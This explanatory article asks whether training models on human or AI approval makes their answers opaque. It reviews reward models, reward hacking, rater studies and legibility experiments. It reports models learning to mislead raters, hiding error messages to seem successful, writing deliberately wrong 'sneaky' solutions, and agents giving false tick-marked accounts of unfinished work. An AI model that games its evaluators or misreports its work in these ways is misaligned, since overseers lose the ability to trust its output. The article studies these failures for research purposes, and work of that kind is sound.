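# Does training AI models to seem intelligent make their answers opaque and full of jargon?

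## What the question asks, and how a model's style is trained

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Before releasing a model, developers usually train it further on comparisons between answers, in which people or automated judges pick the one they rate higher. Developers also use similar comparisons to rank finished models. A judge can see at once how an answer looks but often lacks the time or knowledge to check how good it is. This raises the worry that such training favours apparent intelligence, meaning how clever or expert an answer seems to the judge, and that models end up writing prose that sounds learned but tells the reader little. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, describe a widespread sense that AI text has recently become harder to follow. Prose can be hard to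 follow in several ways, and these need not have a single cause.

Suppose someone asks a model, "Why does bread go stale?" It might answer in any of these ways:

- Plain and informative: "The starch in bread slowly hardens into crystals. Cold speeds this up, so bread goes stale faster in the fridge than on the counter. Heating it softens the crumb again for a while."
- Decorative jargon: "Staling reflects starch retrogradation, a progressive recrystallisation phenomenon. Refrigeration potentiates its kinetics relative to ambient storage, whereas thermal reprocessing effects a transient restoration of crumb compliance."
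- Vague: "Bread goes stale for many reasons. Ingredients, storage and the surrounding environment all play a part, and attention to these factors can make a real difference to freshness and overall quality."
- Compressed shorthand: "Starch-recrystallisation, not drying. Fridge worst, freezer stalls it, reheat resets crumb till next cool. Crust separate: crumb-moisture uptake."

A home baker could fairly call all of these answers opaque except the plain one. An answer is opaque to the extent that its intended reader cannot work out what it means, whatever the cause. The opaque answers differ a good deal in how much information they contain. The jargon answer contains the same claims as the plain one in about the same space, and replacing its long words with short ones would lose nothing. The vague answer contains almost no claim that a reader could check. The shorthand answer contains more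 than the plain one. Its last four words alone mean that the crust softens for a different reason, because it soaks up water from the crumb.

Their likely causes differ too. Decorative jargon adds only an air of expertise, which suggests that whoever judged the answers was impressed by expertise. Shorthand saves words, which suggests some pressure for short output. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) suggest that vague statements may draw fewer penalties because they are harder to prove wrong. They treat jargon and vagueness as separate faults. Their example of jargon rewrites a plain sentence about exercise, blood pressure and body weight, turning healthy blood pressure into "hemodynamic homeostasis" and weight control into "adipocyte lipolysis". As real answers often do, this example mixes decoration with content, since lipolysis is the breakdown of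 fat, a mechanism that the plain sentence leaves out.

Technical terms are useful to readers who know them. Cereal chemists use "retrogradation" for what starch does in a stale loaf because the word is shorter than the explanation and identifies the process exactly. Jargon here means a specialist term, or one the model has made up, that the intended reader doesn't know and the answer doesn't explain. A sentence that is plain to a food scientist can therefore be jargon to a baker, so counting long words isn't enough to identify jargon. The rating guidelines in *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset for training the scoring models described below, reflect this distinction. Raters recorded whether an answer's vocabulary suited children or experts, and they rated helpfulness and clarity on separate scales.

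### The training steps that can shape style

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast amount of human writing. This produces a base model, which continues a text but does not yet reliably answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model, was given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied the right name, then continued with stray dates and other leftover web page text. A base model can imitate many styles but has no settled one. Its prose is also comparatively human. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared the style of model and human text in several genres. In English, a base model had the best overall result, while some instruction-tuned versions did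 badly. The comparison cannot isolate a single cause, but it suggests that much of what people recognise as AI style enters after pretraining.

Instruction tuning comes next. Developers show the model questions paired with good responses and train it to imitate the responses word by word. Without this step, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, a model that receives a quiz question may produce more quiz questions instead of an answer. The model learns the style of the example responses along with their content. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 used about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people, whereas the later open model Tülu 3 used about a million, mostly written by other models. A verbal habit that one model picked up in training can therefore pass to another, which makes it hard to trace a habit to the step that first produced it.

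Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then trains the model towards answers that people are likely to prefer. People compare two or more answers to the same prompt and mark which they like better. Developers use these choices, called the preference signal, to train a reward model, which is usually a language model altered to return a single number for any answer instead of more text. The model in training then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Methods that need less computation, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and learn directly from the pairs of compared answers. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style, so it is an obvious place to look for the source of a stylistic fault.

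Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the scores of two answers into a probability that a judge prefers one of them. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose the jargon answer about bread scores 2 and the plain answer scores 1. The gap is 1, so the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, meaning judges should pick the jargon answer in about 73 of 100 comparisons. Equal scores give 0.5. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73. Developers train the reward model by adjusting it to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. The calculation doesn't include the reasons for those choices. One rater may pick an answer because it is right and another because it sounds authoritative, but both choices are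 recorded in the same way.

When developers optimise a model against these scores, they usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model's word probabilities move away from their starting values. This keeps the model's style close to what it was, unless a change raises the score by more than it raises the penalty.

Training was meant to reward clear writing from the start. The labelling instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, list "Writing in clear language" as an example of helpful behaviour and tell raters to value answers that do not ramble. Such instructions show what the score was supposed to measure, but not how raters behaved when they compared a fluent, expert-sounding answer with a simpler one on a subject they knew little about.

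Human comparisons are expensive, so developers also use AI judges, which are language models prompted to choose the better of two answers or to grade one. Lambert reproduces an early and influential judging prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. It includes instructions to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, "depth, creativity, and level of detail", and not to be swayed by the order or length of the answers, but no instruction to consider whether the user could follow the answer. An AI judge is also a poor substitute for a puzzled reader, because it is likely to know many terms that the user does not. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf AI judges underrate expert human writing relative to fluent model prose. If developers trained a model on those verdicts, it would learn to write worse.

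The remaining step uses verifiable rewards, which the model earns when a program checks its result and finds it correct. In Lambert's example, the model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A short script extracts the final figure from the response, compares it with 77, and awards 1 point for a match. For computer code, the check is usually a set of tests that the code must pass. The quality of the writing that leads up to the result doesn't affect the reward.

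This kind of training became popular with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, models that write out long reasoning before they answer, and it has since taken a growing share of the computing power that developers use. Many developers have also dropped the penalty on drifting from the starting model during this step, partly because a program that checks sums is harder to exploit than a reward model. Dropping the penalty removes one of the constraints on the model's style. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) attributes some of the strange language in current models' reasoning to training on verifiable rewards. However, reasoning text is not the same as the final answer, and the order of the training steps varies. DeepSeek finished R1 with a round that mixed verifiable rewards and preference-based reward models, so its last step still included a proxy for readers' preferences. How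 much a late round like that repairs the prose has to be tested.

### When opacity counts as reward hacking

The score in RLHF stands in for something developers cannot measure directly. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He argued that it gives high scores to what looks good to human raters, which is not the same as solving the user's problem, and that a model soon learns to exploit the difference.

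This is called reward hacking, which means raising the score that training measures without achieving what the score was meant to stand for. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, traces it to the detail lost when developers reduce complicated human values to a simple score. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) takes a formal definition from earlier work by Skalse and colleagues. A stand-in score is "unhackable" with respect to the true goal if raising the score's expected value can never lower the goal's expected value. This is a demanding condition, and approval would fail it if a model could win more approval with the jargon answer about bread than with the plain one, and readers learned less from the jargon answer.

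Opacity is a case of reward hacking when the score rises but the reader's understanding or the answer's usefulness does not. To establish this, researchers have to show that the opaque wording earned a higher score and measure, independently of the score, what readers got out of it. A sample of bad prose is not evidence that the wording raised the score or that it failed to help readers. Decorative jargon and vagueness could both qualify if judges rewarded them.

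Compressed shorthand is harder to classify as reward hacking. Suppose developers reward a model for correct solutions in few words, and it learns to write like the last of the four bread answers. If they wanted only short, correct solutions, the model did what they wanted, and the fault is that their goal left out the reader. Anyone calling this reward hacking would have to show that readability was part of the goal from the start. It is also not reward hacking when a model uses more technical terms because its users are specialists who read them faster.

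### Claims that need separate evidence

The statement that training for approval fills answers with jargon bundles together several claims, each of which could be true without the others.

- Judges like jargon. The test is to show them pairs of answers that match in content and differ in vocabulary.
- Training on their judgements increases jargon. This calls for a comparison of the same model before and after preference training, on the same questions.
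- The added jargon carries no information. To find out, someone has to rewrite the answers in plain words and see whether they keep their content and their approximate length.

Even if judges like jargon, their preference may not change the model much. They may care more about qualities that discourage jargon, or the drift penalty may outweigh the small gain in score. Jargon could also increase when judges are indifferent to it, if the better-informed answers in the training data were also more technical and the reward model learned to associate the two. If the new terms carry information, a model that has become much harder to read may still have become more useful to some readers.

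Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a dataset behind several widely used reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4 per cent of the time. If jargon were the only difference between the answers, the Bradley–Terry formula would give it a score advantage of about 0.18. An advantage that small barely affects any single comparison, but a model in training could gain it on answer after answer, so a slight preference among annotators might become a firm habit in the model. However, the answers in such pairs differ in many other ways, and the more technical one may simply have been better. The 54.4 per cent is a reason to suspect that annotators like jargon, but it doesn't measure what training does to a model's prose or whether the terms were empty.

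There are three competing views. The rater explanation is that answers become opaque because judges reward answers that sound expert. The no-reader explanation, which Clark and colleagues put forward, is that answers become opaque because training rewards correct and short output that no person has to understand. The sceptical view is that preference training on the whole favours clear answers, so there is no general push towards opacity.

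## The view that judges reward answers that sound expert

According to the rater explanation, answers become opaque even though neither developers nor raters want them to. Take a rater who is comparing the plain and the jargon answers about stale bread, has a few minutes for the pair and has never studied cereal chemistry. In its strongest form the argument goes like this:

1. The rater cannot check the content. Finding out whether cold really speeds up staling would take longer than the task allows.
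2. The rater still has to pick an answer, and so goes by signs of expertise. Among people this is a sensible habit, since someone who talks like a chemist usually knows some chemistry.
3. Jargon is one of those signs, and it costs the model nothing. A person has to study before using "retrogradation" correctly, which is why the word is evidence of study. A model that has learned from great quantities of technical prose can produce the word as easily as "hardening".
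4. Training amplifies the preference. If answers with technical terms win a little more often, the reward model learns to score such terms a little higher, and the model in training uses more of them.
5. Opaque text also hides mistakes. A rater who follows a sentence may notice that it is false, whereas a rater who is lost has nothing definite to object to. The same error therefore costs less in the jargon answer than in the plain one.

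Chat models can easily be made to produce jargon. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) got them to write like experts with a one-sentence instruction that asked for "complex language, long words and technical terms". The rest of the argument consists of assumptions about judges and training. Raters may be able to check more than assumed, or they may dislike words they don't know.

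### What raters can check and what they go by

Raters miss errors, even in answers they give the top rating. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models at OpenAI to critique other models' work. These critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that had been rated "flawless", although most of those tasks were not coding tasks, which the critics had trained on. The error rate can't be calculated without knowing how many answers the critics reviewed. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that when raters had three to ten minutes per answer, RLHF raised their approval but hardly improved the answers' correctness.

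Developers can, however, pay for more time or better judges so that more of each answer gets checked. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) sets out a method for choosing panels of specialists whose standards then calibrate AI judges. Besides subject knowledge, its designers favour people who regularly have to defend their conclusions at work, such as analysts and investigators, and they look for the ability to notice when a superficially adequate answer is "smuggling in assumptions". Candidates work through trial cases before they join. The rater explanation assumes that judges cannot check answers well, which would be less true of a panel like this, at least for the questions it reviews.

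When answers are hard to check, raters seem to judge them by surface qualities. Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and another group to rate the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the ratings most, while factual errors and misreadings of the request lowered them much less. The researchers also included answers that belonged to a different question. Raters marked these as less factual, although the facts in them were no worse, so their poor overall impression had affected a judgement that should have been separate.

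*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern over three rounds of evaluation. Evaluators often conflated correctness, relevance and consistency, and they relied more on surface cues (fluency, orderly structure and plausible-looking citations) as the tasks became denser. As a result, they accepted wrong but well-formed answers as credible. Jargon may be another such cue, but the study does not identify it as one.

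Hosking and colleagues come closest to testing jargon itself. They proposed that complex language might lead annotators to think the writer is knowledgeable and therefore that the content is true. They had models answer the same prompts in simple and complex language, and in hesitant and assertive tones. Complex answers received slightly higher quality ratings. Across all the answers, rated quality correlated with both perceived complexity (0.53) and perceived assertiveness (0.68). These correlations don't show whether the perceived style affected the quality ratings or the reverse, and raters also tended to see complex answers as assertive.

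The experiment gave less support to the part of the argument about hidden mistakes. Raters overlooked more factual errors in assertive answers, as the argument would predict. But their estimates of factual error hardly changed with complexity, and when the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves, they found fewer factual errors in the complex answers than in the others. A slight preference for complex answers may therefore have been partly justified. "Complex" in this experiment also covers long words in general, which raters may understand.

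### Why a reader might credit obscure text with depth

The rater explanation depends on raters giving the writer the benefit of the doubt when they cannot follow a passage. It fails if they instead assume that the writer is hiding a lack of substance, because they would then mark jargon down.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically how much depends on this assumption. In its simplest example, an AI assistant installs software while the user watches a log, and the assistant can redirect error messages away from that log. A log without errors might then mean that the assistant did nothing, or that an installation failed and the errors were hidden. If the user optimistically assumes that nothing failed, their feedback rewards the assistant for hiding errors.

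In the general version, each course of action has a true value $G$ and an apparent value $G_{obs}$, which is the value the judge expects after seeing only part of what happened. Ordinary RLHF trains towards $G_{obs}$. The overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent value exceeds the true one:

$$E^{+} = \max(0,\; G_{obs} - G)$$

Lang and colleagues compare the behaviour that RLHF would favour with the behaviour that is truly best. They prove that when the favoured behaviour falls short, it leads evaluators to overestimate it more (deceptive inflation), sacrifices real performance to make a better impression (overjustification), or does both. In a second example, an assistant clutters its output with needlessly detailed logs.

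Both failures have obvious counterparts in prose. Jargon that hides a gap in an explanation makes the explanation seem better than it is, and jargon added to a sound explanation makes it less clear in order to impress. However, the proof concerns judges who can't see everything the model does, while a rater sees every word of a jargon-filled answer. Lang and colleagues do suggest that an evaluator who sees everything but doesn't fully understand it may also miss a lie. Their proof also assumes that the judge doesn't know how the model tends to behave. A judge who knew this exactly and reasoned perfectly would value answers correctly on average, so the model would gain nothing by padding them.

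In *The Guru Effect*, Sperber (2010) suggests that trust in an author can lead readers to think well of writing they don't understand. Obscurity normally counts as a flaw, but the followers of an intellectual guru often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". Because they trust the author, they have reason to believe that a difficult passage contains something worth finding, and they may blame themselves if they don't find it. Sperber adds that the effect can reinforce itself as it spreads, since each admirer's praise gives other readers a further reason to trust the author, even if none of them has understood the text.

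The comparison with AI is imperfect because Sperber's readers know whose book they are reading, whereas raters often compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. An answer's authority would therefore have to come from its wording, or from a general belief that AI systems know a great deal.

*The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects* (Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) tested the part of Sperber's account that concerns authority. The researchers showed meaningless statements to 10,195 people in 24 countries and credited each statement at random to a scientist or a spiritual guru. People rated the nonsense 0.70 points more credible on a seven-point scale when it was credited to the scientist, and the difference had the same direction in every country. So trust in a source carries over to text that nobody could understand. The study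 did not test whether obscurity itself adds credibility, because all the statements were obscure. The scientist was also explicitly identified as a scientist, which is a much stronger signal than a few technical words in an anonymous answer.

Readers can also supply the missing sense when they don't see the writer as a guru. Thane Ruthenis (2025) argues in *A Bear Case* that language models feel smart when an output allows several interpretations and the reader picks a sensible one, then gives the model credit for it. Summaries from Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that writes research reports, at first seemed "so information-dense and intelligent" to Ruthenis. Most turned out to be poor, and the impression wore off once Ruthenis had learned to recognise this.

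Ruthenis concludes that quick impressions of how smart a model is are easy to game, but attributes this to an appealing personality rather than technical vocabulary. After an update to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models, people reported that it felt much smarter when, in Ruthenis's view, OpenAI had only improved its manner. This supports the claim that a model can seem smarter without becoming smarter, but it doesn't show whether jargon is a good way to achieve that. A friendly, clear answer might work better. The essay's broader forecast of steep diminishing returns in AI has not aged well, but the observation about impressions doesn't depend on it.

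### How training could turn a slight preference into a habit

In *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024), Andrej Karpathy calls the reward model a "vibe check" and compares RLHF with the training of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. AlphaGo learned from winning and losing. Karpathy imagines training it on human preferences instead. People would say which of two board positions they liked better, perhaps 100,000 times, and the program would train against a reward model built from their choices.

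Karpathy expects this to fail for two reasons. A position that looks good to people may not be a winning one. The worse problem is that the program would soon find strange positions that happen to get a very high score because they resemble nothing in the reward model's training data. A language model can similarly get a high score for an answer that just repeats the word "the". Developers therefore have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

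People easily recognise a string of repeated words as nonsense, and developers can add it to the training data as a bad answer, though Karpathy notes that the model will then produce other examples. Jargon that impresses raters would be harder to remove, because the same raters supply the corrections. Karpathy's post is about proxies in general and does not mention jargon, but it explains why training could correct stranger errors and still miss one that people share.

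Karpathy nevertheless considers RLHF a net benefit. Choosing the best of several answers is often much easier than writing a good one, so raters can teach a model things they couldn't do themselves. His example is a poem about paperclips. This is a real objection to any claim that raters without expertise must do harm. It is strongest when raters can judge an answer's quality just by reading it. It is weaker for an explanation of a medical test, because a reader can enjoy the explanation and still be misinformed.

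A more recent version of the worry concerns AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post of April 2026, says that the apparent quality of models' work is improving faster than its actual quality, especially on tasks that are hard to check. A model that has left a job unfinished may produce a long list of things it did, with tick marks, which conveys little except the false impression that the job is done. The post attributes this to the way developers grade such tasks during reinforcement learning. Its evidence comes mostly from one researcher's experience of pushing two Claude models to their limits, which is not how most people use them. The post is about overselling and doesn't single out technical language, though such language could well be part of the appearance of success if that is what graders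 reward.

Hosking and colleagues found weak evidence that preference training itself may make models sound more assertive. When they compared answers of equal rated quality, Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models they tested. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in many ways besides RLHF. The evidence also concerns assertiveness, so a link between preference training and jargon remains a conjecture.

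### A worked example of selection

A small calculation shows when a taste for jargon does harm and when it is merely a nuisance. All its numbers are invented.

Suppose a model writes many answers to one question. Each answer has a usefulness signal $q$, which measures how good its content is, and an amount of jargon $j$. Both follow a standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they are independent, so an answer with good content is no more likely than another to be full of jargon. The judge's score and the true usefulness to the reader are

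$$\text{score} = a\,q + b\,j \qquad\qquad \text{usefulness} = q - c\,j$$

Here $a$ is how strongly the judge responds to content, $b$ is how strongly it responds to jargon, and $c$ is how much the jargon hurts the reader. Let $b = 0.3$ and $c = 0.8$. As a simple stand-in for training, the model writes 16 answers and the judge keeps the one it scores highest.

These values describe plausible judges if we interpret them as Bradley–Terry scores. With $b = 0.3$, a judge comparing two answers with equal content picks the one with one standard deviation more jargon about 57% of the time. With $a = 1$, a judge picks an answer whose content is one standard deviation better about 73% of the time. With $a = 0.2$, that falls to 55%, which is close to guessing.

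The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages $1.77\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. For normal variables, an answer with score $s$ has an expected $q$ of $as/(a^2+b^2)$ and an expected $j$ of $bs/(a^2+b^2)$. Putting in the winning score gives

$$E[q] = \frac{1.77\,a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}} \qquad\qquad E[j] = \frac{1.77\,b}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}$$

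and therefore

$$E[\text{usefulness}] = 1.77\,\frac{a - bc}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}$$

An average answer has a usefulness of 0, so this is the change that selection brings about. For three judges who like jargon equally but differ in how well they can check content, the results are:

| Response to content ($a$) | Content of the winner ($q$) | Jargon in the winner ($j$) | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
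| 1 | +1.70 | +0.51 | +1.29 |
| 0.24 | +1.11 | +1.38 | 0 |
| 0.2 | +0.98 | +1.47 | −0.20 |

The square root is always positive, so the sign depends only on $a - bc$. Selection does harm when

$$a < bc$$

The threshold is the judge's taste for jargon multiplied by the damage jargon does, which with these numbers is 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24. If the judge's response to content is weaker than that, picking the highest-scoring answer leaves readers worse off. A judge who checks well can like jargon and still choose useful answers, so the danger arises when judges can check little.

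In the harmful case, the developer would see nothing wrong. The winning score still rises, by about 0.64, and the content improves. The reader is worse off only because the added jargon hurts more than the better content helps. The same selection helps a specialist who knows all the terms, because $c$ is close to zero for that reader.

The assumption that $q$ and $j$ are independent most needs scrutiny. If good content and jargon tend to go together, a judge who picks jargon also gets some good content. A correlation of 0.3, also an invented figure, cancels the harm at $a = 0.2$ almost exactly. Hosking and colleagues found a lower error rate in complex answers, which suggests that some such link exists. If raters dislike jargon, $b$ is negative and selection removes the jargon.

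### What the view predicts

If the rater explanation is right, answers should contain more jargon where raters are less expert. In the example, lowering $a$ from 1 to 0.2 nearly triples the jargon in the winning answer, although the judge's taste for it stays the same. A fair test would vary the raters but keep the subject fixed, because developers have reason to send technical questions to expert raters, and good answers to those questions need more technical terms. In earlier experiments that Hoogeveen and colleagues review, irrelevant neuroscience and meaningless equations made claims seem better only to people without training in those fields, which fits the prediction. Later replications suggest, though, that pictures of brains alone do not produce the effect.

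A different mechanism would lead to the opposite prediction. *Superhuman articulacy as an LLM safety target* (2026) collects labels that coding agents made up and never explained, such as "end-of-episode parallelization". One cause it proposes is that AI judges often see the entire record of an agent's work when they grade it. Such a judge can look up what a label refers to, so the agent has little reason to explain it. If that is right, grading by a better-informed judge could lead to more opaque writing than grading by an ignorant one, even if neither judge prefers answers that sound expert.

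If the rater explanation is right, jargon should also increase as optimisation continues, and most of the added terms should be decorative. With $a = 0.2$, the winner's jargon averages 0.86 when the judge picks from 4 answers, 1.47 with 16 and 1.95 with 64, while the change in usefulness is −0.11, −0.20 and −0.26. The increase should slow if raters learn to see through the style, as Ruthenis did with Deep Research. But a reward model trained on their earlier choices would keep rewarding jargon until developers retrained it on newer choices.

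## The view that hard prose comes from training without readers

In the no-reader explanation, a verifiable reward depends only on the result. If developers also penalise length, a short response scores higher than a long one with the same result, whether or not a person could follow it. Over thousands of problems, the model might come to write like the shorthand answer about stale bread, leaving out every article, verb and explanation that the result doesn't need. Such prose isn't an attempt to impress anyone, and a rater who goes by fluency and polish would probably mark it down.

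The lack of a reader only removes a constraint on a model's language. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* contrasts this with instruction tuning, in which the model stays close to human language because it imitates examples. Training on verifiable rewards puts no such pressure on the reasoning, so its language can drift in any direction. In the paper's example, a small Llama model trained this way on school maths changed its style and also what some of its terms referred to. A length penalty, by contrast, pushes the language towards fewer tokens (the words and pieces of words that models read and write).

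### What a length penalty does

Developers have practical reasons to want short output. Every token costs computing time, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The simplest penalty subtracts a small amount for each token:

$$\text{reward} = \text{correct (1 or 0)} - \lambda \times \text{number of tokens}$$

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports training a Llama model with one billion parameters on this reward, with λ set to 0.005. After 50 training steps, the model's average response to a set of grade-school maths problems had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. The training favoured this change because the length penalty fell by more than the accuracy did. With these averages, the formula gives a reward per problem of about 0.147 for the starting model (0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4) and about 0.209 for the later one (0.356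 − 0.005 × 29.4).

A milder length penalty can shorten responses without reducing accuracy. In *ExpThink* (2026), the harshest setting cut responses from roughly 7,600 tokens to under 500 within 100 training steps, and accuracy on competition maths fell from about 55% to below 35%. A gentler setting cut them from about 7,300 tokens to 2,600, and accuracy rose above 65%. Much of the longer reasoning was evidently unnecessary.

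These results are about length and accuracy, not readability. A shorter text is easier to read if the model has dropped repetition, but harder if it has dropped the words that connect one step to the next.

Both experiments also shortened worked solutions, whereas users mostly complain about answers. In July 2026, the computer scientist Peter Henderson suggested a possible link, which is that a model's reasoning language leaks into its answers. This is plausible because the same network writes both, and the answer comes right after the reasoning. A model that coins a label while working through a problem may keep using it in the answer, where the user sees it for the first time. The label would be jargon but not decoration, since it has a definite meaning. If Henderson is right, unexplained terms in an answer should often be traceable to the reasoning before it.

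### An early experiment with and without a checker

Two years before the current complaints, researchers at OpenAI found that training a model for correctness made its prose worse. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became very good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer because it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

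The researchers then gave human contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct. The contractors did this reliably with solutions the model wrote before the training. They were slower and made more mistakes with solutions from the trained model, especially on problems it could not reliably solve, where checking was most useful.

This is good evidence for one half of the no-reader explanation, that prose can become opaque even when no judge has preferred opaque prose. It is not evidence for the other half, that models develop shorthand, because the solutions became longer. Without a length penalty, the model had no reason to abbreviate.

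Kirchner and colleagues next added a kind of reader to the training. In their prover-verifier game, a much smaller model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The large model, the prover, writes solutions in two roles. The helpful role earns the most for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky role earns the most for wrong solutions that it scores highly. The verifier then trains again on a mixture that includes the new deceptive solutions, and another round begins. The aim is a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and rejects any wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write (soundness).

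As the rounds went on, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as before training, and it solved many more problems. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, about 60% compared with 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax.

The results depended heavily on the verifier's size. The method worked with verifiers that had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in pretraining. With a verifier ten times smaller than that, the prover's solutions were weak and full of filler such as "Let us introduce some useful notations to explain about some useful labels". With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow. The researchers say that poorly chosen training settings may have contributed to both failures,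 but the verifier's ability could also explain them. A judge that can barely check a solution may accept empty talk, as the rater explanation predicts. Clear explanations are unnecessary for a judge as capable as the writer, and probably for many AI judges.

In this experiment, "legible" means only that people in a hurry could tell right solutions from wrong ones, not that they learned anything from them. The method also depends on problems with known answers, so it would be hard to apply to a question like whether to rent or buy a home.

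Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the tax might shrink if one model solved the problem and another wrote up the solution. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried this. They trained a solver for correctness, then trained a "translator" to turn its solutions into a form that a small verifier could check, while keeping the solver's answer. The results on a test set of school maths problems were:

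| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator lost almost no accuracy, so clear writing may not require giving up accuracy. Kim and Lee note that their ordinary game may have done badly partly because its prover had no room to reason before writing its solution. They also did not test the translated solutions on people, so the experiment shows that translation preserves accuracy, but not that it helps readers. A chat model already works in two similar stages, reasoning first and then writing an answer. If Henderson is right about leakage, the model does too little translating in the second stage.

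### How 14 models write

Clark and colleagues examined ordinary answers from 14 current models in October 2026. Nine were at or near the frontier: Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5 from Anthropic, the Luna, Terra and Sol versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the open-weight models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and three versions of Olmo 3 7B from the Allen Institute for AI (a base model, an instruct model for everyday chat and a "think" model that reasons at length before it answers).

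The researchers collected three kinds of text:

- Chat: the 12 models that can hold a conversation discussed ten topics, such as learning the guitar at 40 or getting a first dog. Another model played the user, and most conversations ran to 12 replies.
- Coding: the nine larger models looked for bugs in five public software projects, fixed them and answered questions from a simulated owner.
- Essays: all 14 models wrote ten essays on each of seven school assignments, 980 in total.

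In this text they counted features that earlier experiments had linked to slower or more effortful reading. The examples come from the models' replies.

| Feature | Example | Why it may slow a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Object relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | The word order is less usual, and nothing marks where the clause begins |
| Verb made from a noun | "calendar it" | The reader expects a noun and has to reinterpret it |
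| Lifeless subject with a verb meant for living things | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | The subject and verb do not fit literally |
| Three or more stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader has to work out which nouns belong together |
| Long distance between related words | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords" | The reader has to remember "guitar" until "teaches" |
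| Word pair that never occurs in a reference collection | "verified red" | Unexpected words take longer to read |
| High perplexity, meaning words that are hard to predict from the two before them | "idempotent config reinstalls" | As above |

Most of these features can also save words. "Calendar it" is shorter than "put it in your calendar", and a reduced relative clause omits an optional "that", so Clark and colleagues expected to find these features in models under pressure to be brief.

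They compared the models with roughly similar human text: film and television subtitles for chat, Stack Exchange posts for coding, and 2,934 highly rated student essays. All nine larger models paired lifeless subjects with lively verbs more often than people did, and used more rare word sequences. Most also left longer gaps between grammatically linked words, stacked more nouns together and, in chat, used more relative clauses without "that".

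The evidence for the first two differences comes only from the essays. The researchers did not count lifeless subjects in the human chat and coding texts, and they had already used those texts as the reference for judging which word sequences were rare. The student writers were in grades 6 to 12, and nobody asked the models to write like students. An educated adult might differ from the students in some of the same ways the models do. Subtitles are an even looser match for chat, since film characters seldom explain practical subjects.

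A second comparison doesn't need matching human text. The researchers had a translation program turn each sentence into Japanese and back into English. This changes the wording but keeps the meaning roughly the same, so "calendar it" might come back as "put it on the calendar". If a feature becomes rarer after translation, the model could have expressed the same content without it.

By this test, nearly all the larger models overused rare word pairs, verbs made from nouns, inanimate subjects and relative clauses without "that". Relative clauses with "that" were less common in their writing than in the paraphrases. This is one of the study's most informative results, because a general increase in complicated grammar should have raised both kinds of clause, while leaving out optional words raises only one. Several effects were smaller in the essays. Clark and colleagues speculate that long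 exchanges require more compression than a single reply.

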